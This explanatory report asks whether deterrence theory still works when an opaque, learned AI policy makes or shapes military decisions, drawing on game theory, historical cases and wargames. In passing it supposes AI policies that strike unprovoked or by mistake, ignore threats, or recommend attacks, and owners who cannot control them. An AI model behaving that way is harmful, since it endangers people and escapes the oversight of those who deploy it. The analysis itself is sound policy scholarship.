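# Can an AI policy be deterred when no one can read how it decides?

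## What does deterrence require the other side to know?

Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an act by making whoever might commit it expect to end up worse off. Strategists developed most of the theory for nuclear weapons during the Cold War, but the same reasoning applies to price wars, lawsuits and parking fines. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) described deterrence as persuading a potential enemy that its own interest lies in avoiding certain actions. In this report, the deterrer is the side that threatens a response, and the target is the side whose act it wants to prevent. The deterrer can use denial, which makes the act unlikely to succeed, or punishment, which leaves the act possible but attaches a severe penalty. According to Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence* (2021), most classic studies rate denial as more reliable. Punishment depends more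 on what the target expects, since the deterrer acts only after the harm is done.

Deterrence theory was developed for people on both sides. Some of the decisions it covers may now come from a learned policy, a rule from situations to actions that training produces and no person writes out. Such a policy might steer a group of drones, defend a computer network or recommend moves to a commander. The policy's owner is the state or organisation that trains it, deploys it and can replace it. If neither the rival nor the owner can read how the policy arrives at its actions, it is not obvious that a threat can influence them. That depends on what a threat needs in order to work.

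### Threats and assurances

In ordinary speech, a threat is a statement that a forbidden act will be punished. Schelling distinguished threats from warnings. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police, and who would obviously want to, is giving a warning because she is reporting an incentive she already has. A threat concerns a response that the deterrer would rather not carry out when the time comes, because it would hurt both sides. Schelling's examples include massive retaliation for a small encroachment and ramming a car that fails to yield. Because the target can see the deterrer's reluctance, a threat needs credibility, which is the degree to which the target expects the deterrer to carry it out, and words alone add very little credibility.

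The remedy is commitment, an arrangement that fixes one's response in advance. A commander can burn the bridge behind the army so that it cannot retreat. A government can give the decision to an agent whose reputation depends on carrying out the threat. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) attributes most failures of deterrence to a loophole that the other side thought the deterrer had left for itself.

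People tend to forget that every threat also contains an assurance that restraint will go unpunished. "One more step and I shoot" gives the listener a choice only if stopping really does prevent the shot. Schelling had half impressed one of his children with the prospect of his anger when another pointed out that "Daddy's mad already." Punishment that has already come, or that will come regardless, is no reason to behave. He makes the same argument about surprise attack, since an enemy convinced that an attack is coming anyway has more reason to strike, and to strike sooner.

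### A small game

A numerical example makes these requirements exact. The target first chooses whether to attack, and the deterrer then chooses whether to punish. The target gains 10 from attacking and loses 100 if punished, so a punished attack leaves it with 10 − 100 = −90. The deterrer loses 5 if it leaves an attack unpunished and 20 if it punishes one. With no attack and no punishment, both get 0.

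| | No punishment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Target attacks | target 10, deterrer −5 | target −90, deterrer −20 |
| Target holds back | target 0, deterrer 0 | target −100, deterrer's payoff left open |

The last cell is left open because a deterrer would punish restraint only by mistake or for motives outside the game. This still matters because the target may see a risk of being punished even if it holds back.

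Suppose the deterrer can make threats but cannot commit to carrying them out. After an attack, it gets −5 if it does nothing and −20 if it retaliates, so it does nothing. A target that thinks one step ahead therefore attacks and gets 10. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. In another Nash equilibrium, the deterrer plans to retaliate against any attack and the target holds back. Attacking would reduce the target's payoff from 0 to −90, and the deterrer gains nothing by dropping a plan it never has to carry out.

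The two differ in what the deterrer would really do after an attack. The game theorist Roger Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits Schelling with helping to bring that question back into game theory. Game theorists had usually reduced a game with several stages to a single simultaneous choice, which tended to hide whether anyone would want to carry out a threat once the other side had acted.

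Commitment can make a threat to retaliate credible. Retaliating leaves the deterrer 15 worse off than giving in, so a further penalty of more than 15 for backing down would make retaliation its better choice, even after an attack. Reputation can supply the penalty. Myerson shows that players who will meet again can settle into either good or bad relations afterwards, and that the prospect of bad relations can make both threats and promises worth keeping. A more unusual way to commit is to let the other side read the program that will make the decision. This is the idea behind program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium among programs that can read one another's code before acting.

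### The gap that deters

Targets are seldom certain about any of this. Let p1 be the chance that the target assigns to punishment after an attack, and p0 the chance that it assigns to punishment after restraint. On average an attack is then worth 10 − 100 × p1 to the target, and holding back is worth −100 × p0. Holding back is the better choice when

−100 × p0 > 10 − 100 × p1,

which rearranges to

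(p1 − p0) × 100 > 10.

The gap p1 − p0, which is the threat's conditionality, has to exceed 0.1. This assumes that the target cares about averages and that punishment hurts equally in both cases. The idea comes from Myerson (2018), who argues in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* that a threat's deterrent value is proportional to this gap.

A high p1, the target's estimate of the chance that it will be punished if it attacks, does not deter an attack on its own. Suppose an attack gains the target 10 and punishment loses it 100. If p1 is 0.15 and p0, the estimated chance of punishment despite restraint, is zero, the target expects −5 from attacking and 0 from holding back, so it holds back. If p1 is 0.95 and p0 is 0.9, it expects −85 from attacking and −90 from holding back, so it attacks. The same calculation applies to threats that leave the response partly to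 chance, provided the forbidden act raises that chance.

Myerson concludes from this that a weak state usually has trouble with p1, because others doubt that it would dare to fight. A very strong state has more trouble with p0, because others find it hard to believe that it will hold back if they comply. They may also suspect that if they accept one line, the strong state will draw another further forward, in which case fighting now can look better than making repeated concessions. He adds that voters tend to reward leaders for showing resolve and to see offers of restraint as weakness, though resolve and restraint count equally in the inequality.

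The two chances also converge when the deterrer cannot see what the target did. In Schelling's example of the secret ballot, a voter who cannot prove how she voted cannot sell her vote, and threatening her is useless too, because any punishment would be unrelated to how she voted. Poor surveillance has a weaker form of the same effect. Suppose a deterrer responds to every alarm, and the alarm sounds after 60 per cent of attacks and in 55 per cent of cases where the target held back. The gap between the two chances is only 0.05, so attacking remains the better choice however resolute the deterrer is.

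### Whose beliefs count

The deterrer's real plans do not appear in the inequality. Both chances are the target's estimates, and in practice so are the 100 and the 10. Robert Jervis based his account of failed deterrence on this point in *Deterrence and Perception* (1983). He argued that an actor is restrained by the loss it perceives multiplied by the probability it perceives, so a threat can fail if the actor misjudges either one.

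His historical cases show that deterrence can fail in many ways. President Theodore Roosevelt warned the factions in a Cuban civil conflict that he would send troops if they raided American property. The threat was credible, but both factions believed that American intervention would help them, so both began harassing Americans. Japan's leaders in 1941 had no doubt that the United States would fight after Pearl Harbor, but many of them expected a limited war followed by a settlement that left Japan in control of East Asia. In the game, this corresponds to a target that expects to lose 8 from punishment instead of 100. Even if retaliation is certain, the target still expects a net gain of 2.

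China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 involves a different term, the target's loss from holding back. American leaders had no intention of threatening China from a conquered North Korea and assumed that everyone knew this. Chinese leaders did not know it, and saw holding back as a serious loss in itself. If the target loses 60 by holding back, instead of 0, the gap needed to restrain it rises from 0.1 to 0.7. A threat that would easily deter an opportunist may therefore be far too weak to deter a frightened government.

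Jervis suspected that misjudging credibility causes more deterrence failures than misjudging values, though he conceded that scholars knew very little about how people judge credibility. He also picked his cases in hindsight from known failures, so while they are good evidence that misperception can defeat a threat, they are a poor guide to how often it does.

The target needs to know little about the deterrer's motives, budget or chain of command, so long as it expects to be sufficiently worse off if it acts than if it refrains. A deterrer that wants to choose the right threat needs to know more. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, holds that "tailoring" deterrence to an opponent requires understanding how that opponent makes decisions. Jervis found that statesmen rarely try to understand this, because they assume their own intentions are obvious.

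### When a learned policy decides

When the target of deterrence is a learned policy, the other side lacks this knowledge of how the target decides. Such a policy is typically a neural network, a very large collection of numbers that training has adjusted until the outputs score well. Anyone with the file can read the numbers, but it is much harder to work out from them what the policy will do when a rival mobilises.

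It matters who cannot read the policy. If only the rival cannot, this is ordinary secrecy, and the owner could clear up the rival's doubts by disclosing the policy. If the owner cannot, disclosure by itself does not resolve those doubts, because the owner does not understand the policy either. A rival with better tools and a stolen copy might even come to understand it better than the owner does. If no one can read it, neither side has an explanation to withhold. "Opaque", used alone, refers to this last case, in which observers can see what the policy does, but no one, including the owner, can tell from reading it why it acts as it does or how it would respond to situations it has not yet met.

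Opacity does not by itself make a threat useless. For punishment to restrain a learned policy, three links have to hold:

1. The deterrer's response is conditional, so that attack really does bring a higher chance of punishment than restraint.
2. The policy registers this difference, through its training or through the information it receives when it acts.
3. Its action changes as a result.

The deterrer can work on conditionality from its own side, with commitments, surveillance and assurances. But a learned policy can fail at registration for reasons unrelated to resolve. If a government announces a red line at a press conference while the policy takes in only radar tracks and fuel levels, the announcement reaches the owner's foreign ministry but not the computation that picks the action. The policy could still register the difference that crossing the line makes if it trained on simulated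 conflicts in which attacks across such lines drew retaliation, though the real line might not resemble the simulated ones closely enough.

A policy can also detect the difference and attack anyway. Training might have rewarded it for taking territory but not penalized it for the damage that followed, so that it weighs the gain of 10 and ignores the loss of 100. A language model could likewise summarize the threat accurately and then recommend the attack. Schelling described both failures in people, writing that threats cannot work on someone who cannot hear them, cannot understand them or cannot control himself. His example was Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister in the early 1950s. Western diplomats tried to explain to him the damage he risked doing to his country, apparently without knowing whether he understood.

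This account does not require the policy to hold beliefs as a person does. For a human target, p1 and p0 are expectations, but for a learned policy they can be shorthand for how its actions vary with the punishment it faces, even if nothing in the network corresponds to either number.

### Working without anyone knowing

A threat can deter an AI policy even when no one can tell that it has. The simplest way to show this is to list every fixed policy that responds only to whether a credible threat and its assurance are in place.

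| Policy | With no threat | Under threat | Effect of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always attacks | attacks | attacks | none |
| Never attacks | holds back | holds back | none |
| Attacks unless threatened | attacks | holds back | deters |
| Attacks only if threatened | holds back | attacks | provokes |

A deterrer that keeps its threat in place observes only the column headed "Under threat", where the policy that never attacks and the policy that attacks unless threatened behave identically. Even after years without an attack, the deterrer cannot tell whether the threat is a waste of money or the only thing preventing one. Withdrawing the threat would reveal the answer, but it would also lead to an attack if the threat was working.

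Jervis points out that states can deter others without meaning to or without knowing it, and can wrongly believe they have succeeded. Through the 1930s Germany deterred Britain far more than its policy warranted, because British leaders feared it would open a war by destroying London from the air. They overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25. The German air force existed mainly to support ground troops and had neither the aircraft nor the plans for such a campaign. German exaggeration added to the fear, but most of it originated in Britain.

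So a threat can work without the deterrer knowing that it works, and an opaque policy could in principle be as responsive to punishment as any government. But doubt still weakens deterrence, because a deterrer that cannot tell whether it faces a policy that always attacks will be somewhat tempted to strike first. A target that notices this temptation has a higher p0, the probability it assigns to being struck even if it holds back. If p0 rises from 0 to 0.3, then p1, the probability it assigns to being struck if it attacks, must exceed 0.4 rather than 0.1 to deter it. If p0 reaches 0.9, even certain retaliation is not enough.

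## Human leaders are opaque too, so what does a learned policy change?

States have threatened one another for thousands of years, often successfully, without being able to see how rival leaders decide. Leaders lie about their intentions, deliberate in secret and sometimes do not know what they will do until a crisis comes. Outsiders can watch what a leader does, but they cannot see the reasons or look up how the leader would respond to something new. The same is true of an opaque AI policy, so opacity alone does not make deterrence hopeless.

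Human leaders are opaque too, but states that threaten them have other evidence to go on. A learned policy may not provide that evidence.

### What stands in for mind reading

Much of that evidence comes from shared psychology. A deterrer knows that a rival would rather not die, lose an army or fall from power, even without a theory of how the rival's brain works. In the previous section's game, this knowledge lets the deterrer roughly estimate the 100 that the target loses if punished. People also notice hesitation and alarm in one another. A Defense One (2025) article on wargaming contrasts this natural skill with people's difficulty interpreting machines, though it presents the contrast as an observation rather than a measured result.

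Institutions also make leaders easier to predict. A leader who wants a war usually has to win the support of ministers, generals and a treasury, and the effort leaves traces such as mobilisation orders and resignations. Diplomats can ask about the other side's troop movements and explain their own. The target of a deterrent threat can use the other side's track record to estimate p1 and p0, the chances of punishment after an attack and after restraint.

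Britain and Argentina had all of this in 1982, after negotiating over the Falkland Islands on and off since the 1960s, but Argentina still invaded and Britain went to war. Richard Ned Lebow studied the case for *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985), a book written with Jervis and Janice Gross Stein, and found miscalculation on both sides. The Argentine junta did not believe that Britain would fight for islands 8,000 miles away, particularly after Britain announced that it would withdraw its patrol ship from the area. British officials expected Argentina to build up diplomatic and economic pressure before using force, so they were slow to issue a serious warning.

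Stein's study of Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 describes another way deterrence can fail, even when the threat is credible. Egypt's leaders knew that Israel was stronger. Israeli intelligence therefore expected them to wait until they had aircraft that could strike Israeli airfields. But President Anwar Sadat found the loss of the Sinai intolerable, and Egypt planned around its weakness with a limited crossing of the Suez Canal, protected by anti-aircraft missiles.

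Like Jervis's earlier cases, these two were selected because they were failures, but they show that a learned policy is fairly compared with a leader whom rivals can badly misread. In both, the observers went wrong by assuming that the other side would reason much as they would. People are just as tempted to assume this about a machine, and they have less reason to.

### What a learned policy changes

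Fear is the most obvious difference. A neural network has no family, career or capital city to lose, and training need not give it a stake in its own survival. Training determines whatever replaces the 100, and a rival cannot estimate it by imagining itself in the policy's position. That makes it harder to choose the right threat, but it does not always make the policy harder to deter, because pride and panic have also driven governments into wars. A policy trained to assign no loss to restraint would need a much smaller gap between p1 and p0 than the frightened government in the earlier example.

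A leader's record is useful because the same person, or at least the same institution, will face the next crisis. The owner of a learned policy can replace it overnight, and outsiders may not notice. Suppose serious crises come twice a year and the owner installs a new version every month. At most two of the year's twelve versions will face a crisis, so a rival will usually be dealing with one that has no record. This weakens deterrence because threats and assurances can no longer rely on reputation. But an owner who discovers that a policy is dangerous can withdraw it within hours, while removing a reckless leader may take an election or a coup.

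Learned policies also tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data. Wars between major powers are rare, so a real crisis will almost certainly differ from the training examples in some way. Human leaders face unprecedented situations too, but they make different mistakes from one another, while a thousand drones running the same policy could all make the same mistake at once. This weakens deterrence because a clear and credible threat may have no effect in a situation that training never covered. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams warns that safety reviews of nuclear forces have assumed that engineers can adequately test the technology, and that this assumption may no longer hold.

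The owner of an opaque policy can sincerely promise restraint and still be wrong about what the policy will do, whereas a leader who makes the same promise may be lying but at least knows the plan. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that even the engineers who build generative models find it hard to trace how a model reached a particular output.

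Suppose the target thinks it 90 per cent likely that the deterrer's promise of restraint is honest, and assumes that a dishonest deterrer will strike regardless. If an honest human leader always keeps the promise, p0 is 0.1. If a learned policy controls the strike instead, and the target believes that even an honest owner's policy would strike by mistake one time in ten, p0 rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and p1 has to exceed 0.29 instead of 0.2. Lonergan sees the same imbalance in autonomous weapons generally, where autonomy may make a threat more credible but weakens reassurance if the adversary doubts that anyone can call the machine off.

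Being able to copy a policy is the one difference that mostly helps. The policy's owner can test a copy in ten thousand invented crises, and so can a rival who is given a copy or steals one. Nobody can do that with a prime minister. It is hard to say how much these tests can establish. A thief could also use them to search for an attack that the policy would not punish.

### Two wargames

There is little direct evidence on any of this. For their report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, ran a wargame set in a future where China dominated East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All sides had AI and autonomous systems. Wong explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed could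 lead to equally fast escalation.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, has published an account of the game's moves. Japan and the United States held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. China then followed its AI's instructions and sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship and shot down unmanned anti-submarine aircraft. In response, Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard. Those were the first deaths, and Wong recalled that it was a different game afterwards. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the fleets, and when they withdrew it declared victory. The American side said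 it would have considered striking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

The one-ship blockade is the clearest example of opacity, because if it was a signal, the Americans could not tell what it meant. The later escalation had more to do with people disagreeing over whether sinking an empty ship was a minor act, which could have happened even if the machines had been perfectly readable.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had caused inadvertent escalation, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those of de-escalation. It judged the danger lowest when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and highest when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement, but according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, it left them reacting to China, which set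 the pace.

RAND called the study exploratory and limited it to conventional conflict. The machines in the game were imagined future systems, so the game is better evidence of how experts expect such systems to behave than of how they would actually behave. One game with one set of players also cannot show whether the same people would have escalated without AI.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran a more controlled test in 2023. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised a fictional nuclear power, Green, whose ally was in a territorial dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple. Purple's moves followed a script that escalated over three rounds, from a crisis to limited strikes to conventional attacks across the region. Players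 were randomly assigned either to receive an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities or to be told that these were unknown, with everything else kept the same.

On most measures this made no detectable difference. Players in both groups combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. But in the last round, players who did not know how Purple used AI chose a significantly harsher conventional response. In the first round, 60 per cent of their choices were moderate signals meant to probe the rival, compared with 36 per cent in the informed group. The average severity of the two groups' choices in that round did not differ significantly.

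That fits the worry that people respond more forcefully when they know little about a rival's machines, but the evidence is weak. Only one of the six main comparisons CSIS reports was statistically significant. With six independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold, there is about a 26 per cent chance that at least one will be significant by luck. Players also discussed their choices in groups, so 29 people gave fewer than 29 independent results. They lacked information that Purple could have disclosed, so the experiment tested ordinary secrecy. No trained policy took part, unlike in later crisis simulations with language models, so the experiment could not show how people respond to a rival whose AI even its owner doesn't understand.

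### Does deterrence theory still apply?

In *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020), James Johnson makes the much stronger claim that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply once intelligent machines enter the nuclear enterprise. Johnson argues that deterrence works only if both sides are rational and the threat and assurance are credible and clearly understood. Johnson thinks AI makes all of these conditions harder to meet by speeding up decisions, adding complexity and blurring the line between nuclear and conventional forces. In another article, Johnson argues that decision-support tools are destabilising because they displace human empathy, creativity and intuition.

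Much of the case concerns weapons. AI might help a state find mobile missile launchers and submarines, and a government that fears losing its means of retaliation has a reason to strike first. That danger would be just as great if every algorithm were public. Opacity becomes relevant when Johnson considers AI systems that an adversary cannot verify. The adversary will be more cautious if it overestimates such a system and less cautious if it underestimates it.

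Johnson also concedes that the discussion is largely speculative, because no one has yet seen AI affect deterrence in a real crisis. The argument gives good reasons to expect that the conditions for deterrence will be harder to meet, but not that the theory will stop applying. We can still use the inequality between p1 and p0 to identify what has gone wrong when a machine misses an assurance or an owner cannot give one. Human intuition is also a less safe baseline than Johnson suggests, since it failed the junta in 1982 and Israeli intelligence in 1973.

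### How much of this exists in 2026

No nuclear-armed state is known to have given a learned policy the authority to launch nuclear weapons. *Computer says, "war"?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) found very little inclination anywhere to fully automate that decision. The nearest precedent, the Soviet Perimeter system, automated part of a retaliatory launch but used rules that people had written.

Governments have also promised to keep nuclear decisions under human control. The United States, Britain and France did so in 2022. At a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, 61 states endorsed a non-binding document that called for the same thing. In November of that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons should stay under human control.

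States have made these promises without an agreed definition of a "human in the loop" or a way to hold one another to it, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). In it, Daryl Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to add AI to their nuclear command systems so that they can process information faster. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, describe less urgency at the Pentagon, which is giving nuclear applications lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Both accounts can be true, because AI can influence nuclear decisions through general-purpose tools for intelligence analysis and planning even if no one treats nuclear AI as a priority.

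American early-warning systems already detect and track possible missile launches semi-automatically, while human operators judge what the data mean. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the next step as software that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence and points out connections that analysts might miss. The US military has already used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets in the 2026 war against Iran. If an official acts on an assessment that no one can explain, a person is formally in control but an opaque system has shaped the decision. If a commander under time pressure follows the machine's recommendation 19 times out of 20, a rival trying to deter that commander has to worry mostly about what the machine will recommend.

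A nuclear war decided by two opaque policies therefore remains hypothetical. Such policies are easier to imagine at lower levels of conflict, where humans react too slowly. Erskine and Miller point to automated responses to cyberattacks and to encounters between autonomous aircraft or submarines, either of which could start a conflict that no one chose. The pledges on nuclear weapons do not cover these cases, and most international talks on military AI have dealt with weapons used during a war rather than systems that might start one.

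## Does unpredictability strengthen a threat or weaken it?

Opacity might also help the deterrer. If a learned policy controls retaliation and no one can predict what it would do after an attack, a cautious adversary may decide not to attack. Strategists made a similar argument about human governments during the Cold War, and part of it is right.

### Leaving something to chance

A government that threatens nuclear war over a border skirmish is hard to believe, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. Schelling suggested threatening a risk of war instead. In a "threat that leaves something to chance", the deterrer starts something that could end in disaster even if it doesn't want a disaster. Suppose two people share a boat and one threatens to capsize it unless the other rows. The threat is not convincing, but rocking the boat is, because the boat could capsize even if the person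 rocking it doesn't want it to.

In a crisis, the risk comes from false alarms, panic, misread signals and officers acting on delegated authority. Schelling thought that Western troops in Europe deterred the Soviet Union partly by creating this risk. Even if they were likely to lose a limited war, fighting one would raise the chance of a general war that neither side wanted.

Threatening a risk of retaliation rather than a certainty also does the deterrer less harm if the threat fails. In the running example, any risk of punishment above 0.1 deters the target, provided the target is safe if it holds back. If the target attacks anyway, a deterrer committed to certain retaliation gets −20. With a 0.15 chance of retaliation, it gets −7.25 on average, because it usually loses only the 5 from letting the attack pass. An unpunished attack does not discredit the threat, either. Schelling compared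 defying such a threat to Russian roulette, where surviving one turn is no evidence that the next will be safer.

An opaque policy may create this kind of risk, but the risk gives the target a reason to comply only if complying reduces it. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that might set off total war on any given day. Its owner could not switch it off, but it would stop once the Soviet Union met the owner's demands, so the Soviet Union could end the danger by complying. Complying would not reduce the danger from a policy that is equally likely to strike whatever the target does.

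Schelling also had doubts about "keeping the enemy guessing". A government that says it may or may not respond, as it sees fit, admits that it has kept the choice for itself, and the enemy can guess that it will choose the course less damaging to itself. He thought keeping the enemy guessing helped only when the outcome depended on events the deterrer could not control.

### The madman strategy

Another way to make a suicidal threat believable is to seem like someone who doesn't mind the consequences. In 1959, the strategist Daniel Ellsberg lectured on the political uses of madness. Richard Nixon later wanted North Vietnam to hear that he was obsessed with communism, impossible to restrain when angry and in control of the nuclear button. According to *Four Types of Madness* (2019), he expected this to bring Ho Chi Minh to Paris within two days, begging for peace. *Trump’s erratic, chaotic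 shifts in strategy follow a long tradition* (Latham, 2026) places Donald Trump's reversals on tariffs and military force in the same tradition.

Nixon tried the strategy in 1969 by raising the alert level of some American nuclear forces, hoping to frighten the Soviet Union into pushing North Vietnam to negotiate. Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump’s Madman Act Doesn’t Work*, report that Moscow eventually noticed the alert but could not tell what it meant. There is some evidence that Soviet officials connected it with their border conflict with China. When Nikita Khrushchev threatened nuclear war over Berlin in the late 1950s, Nixon, then vice president, was impressed by the performance but correctly judged it a bluff. Seitz and Talmadge add that erratic leaders struggle to reassure anyone.

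Broader tests are less one-sided. *Crazy Like a Fox* (McManus, 2019) used news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness, then compared how they fared in international disputes. The reputation harmed general deterrence, the ability to discourage challenges before a crisis begins. During a crisis, it sometimes hurt and sometimes may have helped. McManus attributes the harm to a commitment problem, in which perceived madness makes threats more credible but promises of peace harder to believe, especially when the reputation is very strong. These are historical comparisons, so leaders who seemed mad may have differed from the others in ways the data do not capture.

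The most favourable recent evidence comes from five survey experiments in Schwartz's *Madman or Mad Genius*. Perceived madness gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, but it did the leader significant political harm at home. Experiments can isolate the effect of madness better than history can, although they measure how people respond to an imagined leader rather than what governments do.

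### Doubt about punishment and doubt about restraint

These mixed results make sense if a reputation for recklessness raises both p1, the chance of punishment after an attack, and p0, the chance of punishment after restraint. In the running example, p1 has to exceed p0 by more than 0.1 for the threat to deter.

| How the deterrer appears | p1 | p0 | Value of attacking | Value of holding back | Target's choice |
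|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 0.05 | 0 | 5 | 0 | attacks |
| Somewhat reckless | 0.35 | 0.05 | −25 | −5 | holds back |
| Reckless whatever the target does | 0.5 | 0.45 | −40 | −45 | attacks |
| Unsure to retaliate, reliably restrained | 0.3 | 0.01 | −20 | −1 | holds back |

A timid deterrer can gain from seeming a little mad, because p1, the chance that it strikes a target that attacks, starts low and can rise a lot. If it seems too mad, p0, the chance that it strikes a target that leaves it alone, rises nearly as high. When p1 is 0.5 and p0 is 0.45, the target does better by attacking, even though the deterrer is terrifying. The deterrer in the last row is much less frightening and would probably let an attack pass, but with p1 at 0.3 and p0 at 0.01, the target expects to lose 20 by attacking and only 1 by leaving it alone.

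A threat can deter a target that does not know exactly how likely retaliation is. Suppose the target thinks an opaque policy is equally likely to be one that never retaliates or one that retaliates 60 per cent of the time. It then puts the overall chance of retaliation at 30 per cent, which is enough to deter it if it won't be punished for holding back. But a target that knows nothing about the policy might put the chance of punishment at 50 per cent whether or not it holds back, and then the threat gives it no reason to do so.

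The United States deliberately leaves it unclear whether it would intervene if China attacked Taiwan. Latham argues that this kind of ambiguity still encourages caution, whereas volatility without visible limits does not. China can't be sure how the United States would respond to an attack, but it can expect not to be punished for leaving Taiwan alone.

Myerson makes a similar distinction. A deterrer should keep the time and place of a retaliatory strike secret, so that the enemy cannot concentrate its defences there. It may also want to seem indifferent to the costs of fighting, which he calls "a kind of rational craziness". It can do both without leaving any doubt about what would provoke retaliation. He warns that talking of war without giving clear conditions may also frighten a state's allies into relying on it less.

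With a learned policy, it may be hard to raise p1 without also raising p0. Schelling used the example of a watchdog whose readiness to bite intruders also makes it more likely to bite passers-by. He treated those bites as a drawback for the owner, but they also give people less reason to stay out of the yard. If a policy strikes a restrained target half as often as it strikes an attacker, p1 has to exceed 0.2 instead of 0.1. If it strikes a restrained target nine-tenths as often, even certain retaliation leaves a gap of only 0.1 between p1 and p0, so making the policy more aggressive won't make the threat work. The owner would need to test how often the policy strikes restrained targets compared with attackers.

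### Evidence on assurances

Researchers have studied threats far more than assurances, but Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, measured people's beliefs about both. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers, and threatened to pressure nearby American forces if the United States refused. They randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam for further concessions.

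Respondents then estimated how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States gave in. These estimates correspond closely to p1 and p0. Making China stronger raised the credibility of its threat by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but lowered the credibility of its assurance by about 0.2. A record of restraint raised the credibility of the assurance by about 0.3 points and made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist, with no detectable effect on the credibility of the threat.

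So restraint need not look like weakness, at least to members of the public reading about one hypothetical crisis. Power still helped China overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it damaged the assurance. Cebul and colleagues suggest that power could hurt a state overall if people already believe its threats.

*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) reports that American threats have succeeded only 18 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on how one counts. Pauly argues that coercers face an "assurance dilemma", in which steps that make a threat more credible often make it harder for the target to believe that compliance will bring relief. The book studies attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, drawing on government archives, interviews and recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings. During the 1990s Saddam came to believe that sanctions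 would continue whether or not Iraq admitted weapons inspectors, so he saw little point in admitting them. Across the four cases, targets were more likely to give way after assurances became more believable than after threats did.

Iran is a partial exception. It scaled back its weapons work in 2003, after the American invasion of Iraq, although no one had tried to reassure it. Pauly argues that Iran conceded only in part, moved some of the work out of sight and then began looking for assurances. This explanation is plausible, but it also suggests that a severe enough threat can achieve something with very little assurance.

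In 1941, the United States deliberately left Japan uncertain about future oil supplies. According to Pauly's concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to tighten and loosen the pressure as he saw fit. When Japanese negotiators offered concessions that autumn, the United States added new conditions. Japan's leaders concluded that nothing they did would restore the oil, and they chose war. Pauly concedes that no theory of coercion can fully explain the decisions of such a militaristic government.

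A sincere assurance can also fail because the person who gives it loses control of the weapons. In 1940 a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam unless it surrendered. The city surrendered, but his order to call off the raid reached the air base too late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives. The owner of an opaque policy could lose control in the same way, even without a communication delay, if the policy failed to detect that the target had complied.

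Most of this research concerns compellence, where a state uses threats to make another change what it is already doing. Assurance is usually easier in deterrence, because a deterrer that has left the target alone for years has already demonstrated restraint. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus 2017) finds in a formal model that threats are widely useful, while assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. A state with a stable, familiar policy may therefore never need to give an explicit assurance. An owner that has just replaced its policy has less of a record of restraint to rely on.

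### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The danger is greatest when striking first brings an advantage. Schelling described a homeowner who goes downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, or that the other has the same fear.

Schelling modeled when this fear leads to an attack by giving each side a payoff of 1 for continued peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one and 0 if both attack at once. Each side therefore prefers peace even to a successful surprise attack. He then supposed that each side might attack anyway, through error or irrationality, with a probability that both sides know.

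Suppose one side has an opaque policy that will strike unprovoked with probability P, while its rival has full control of its own forces. If the rival waits, it gets 1 when the policy does nothing and −0.5 when it strikes, which averages 1 − 1.5P. If the rival attacks, it gets 0.5 when the policy does nothing and 0 when it strikes, which averages 0.5 − 0.5P. Waiting is better when P is below 0.5. At P = 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4. At P = 0.6, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2, so even a rival that wants peace has a reason to strike first.

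The owner of the policy can work this out too. An owner that expects the rival to attack gets −0.5 by waiting and 0 by attacking at the same time, so it also has a reason to attack. This is true even if the owner knows the policy is harmless, because the rival acts on its own estimate of P.

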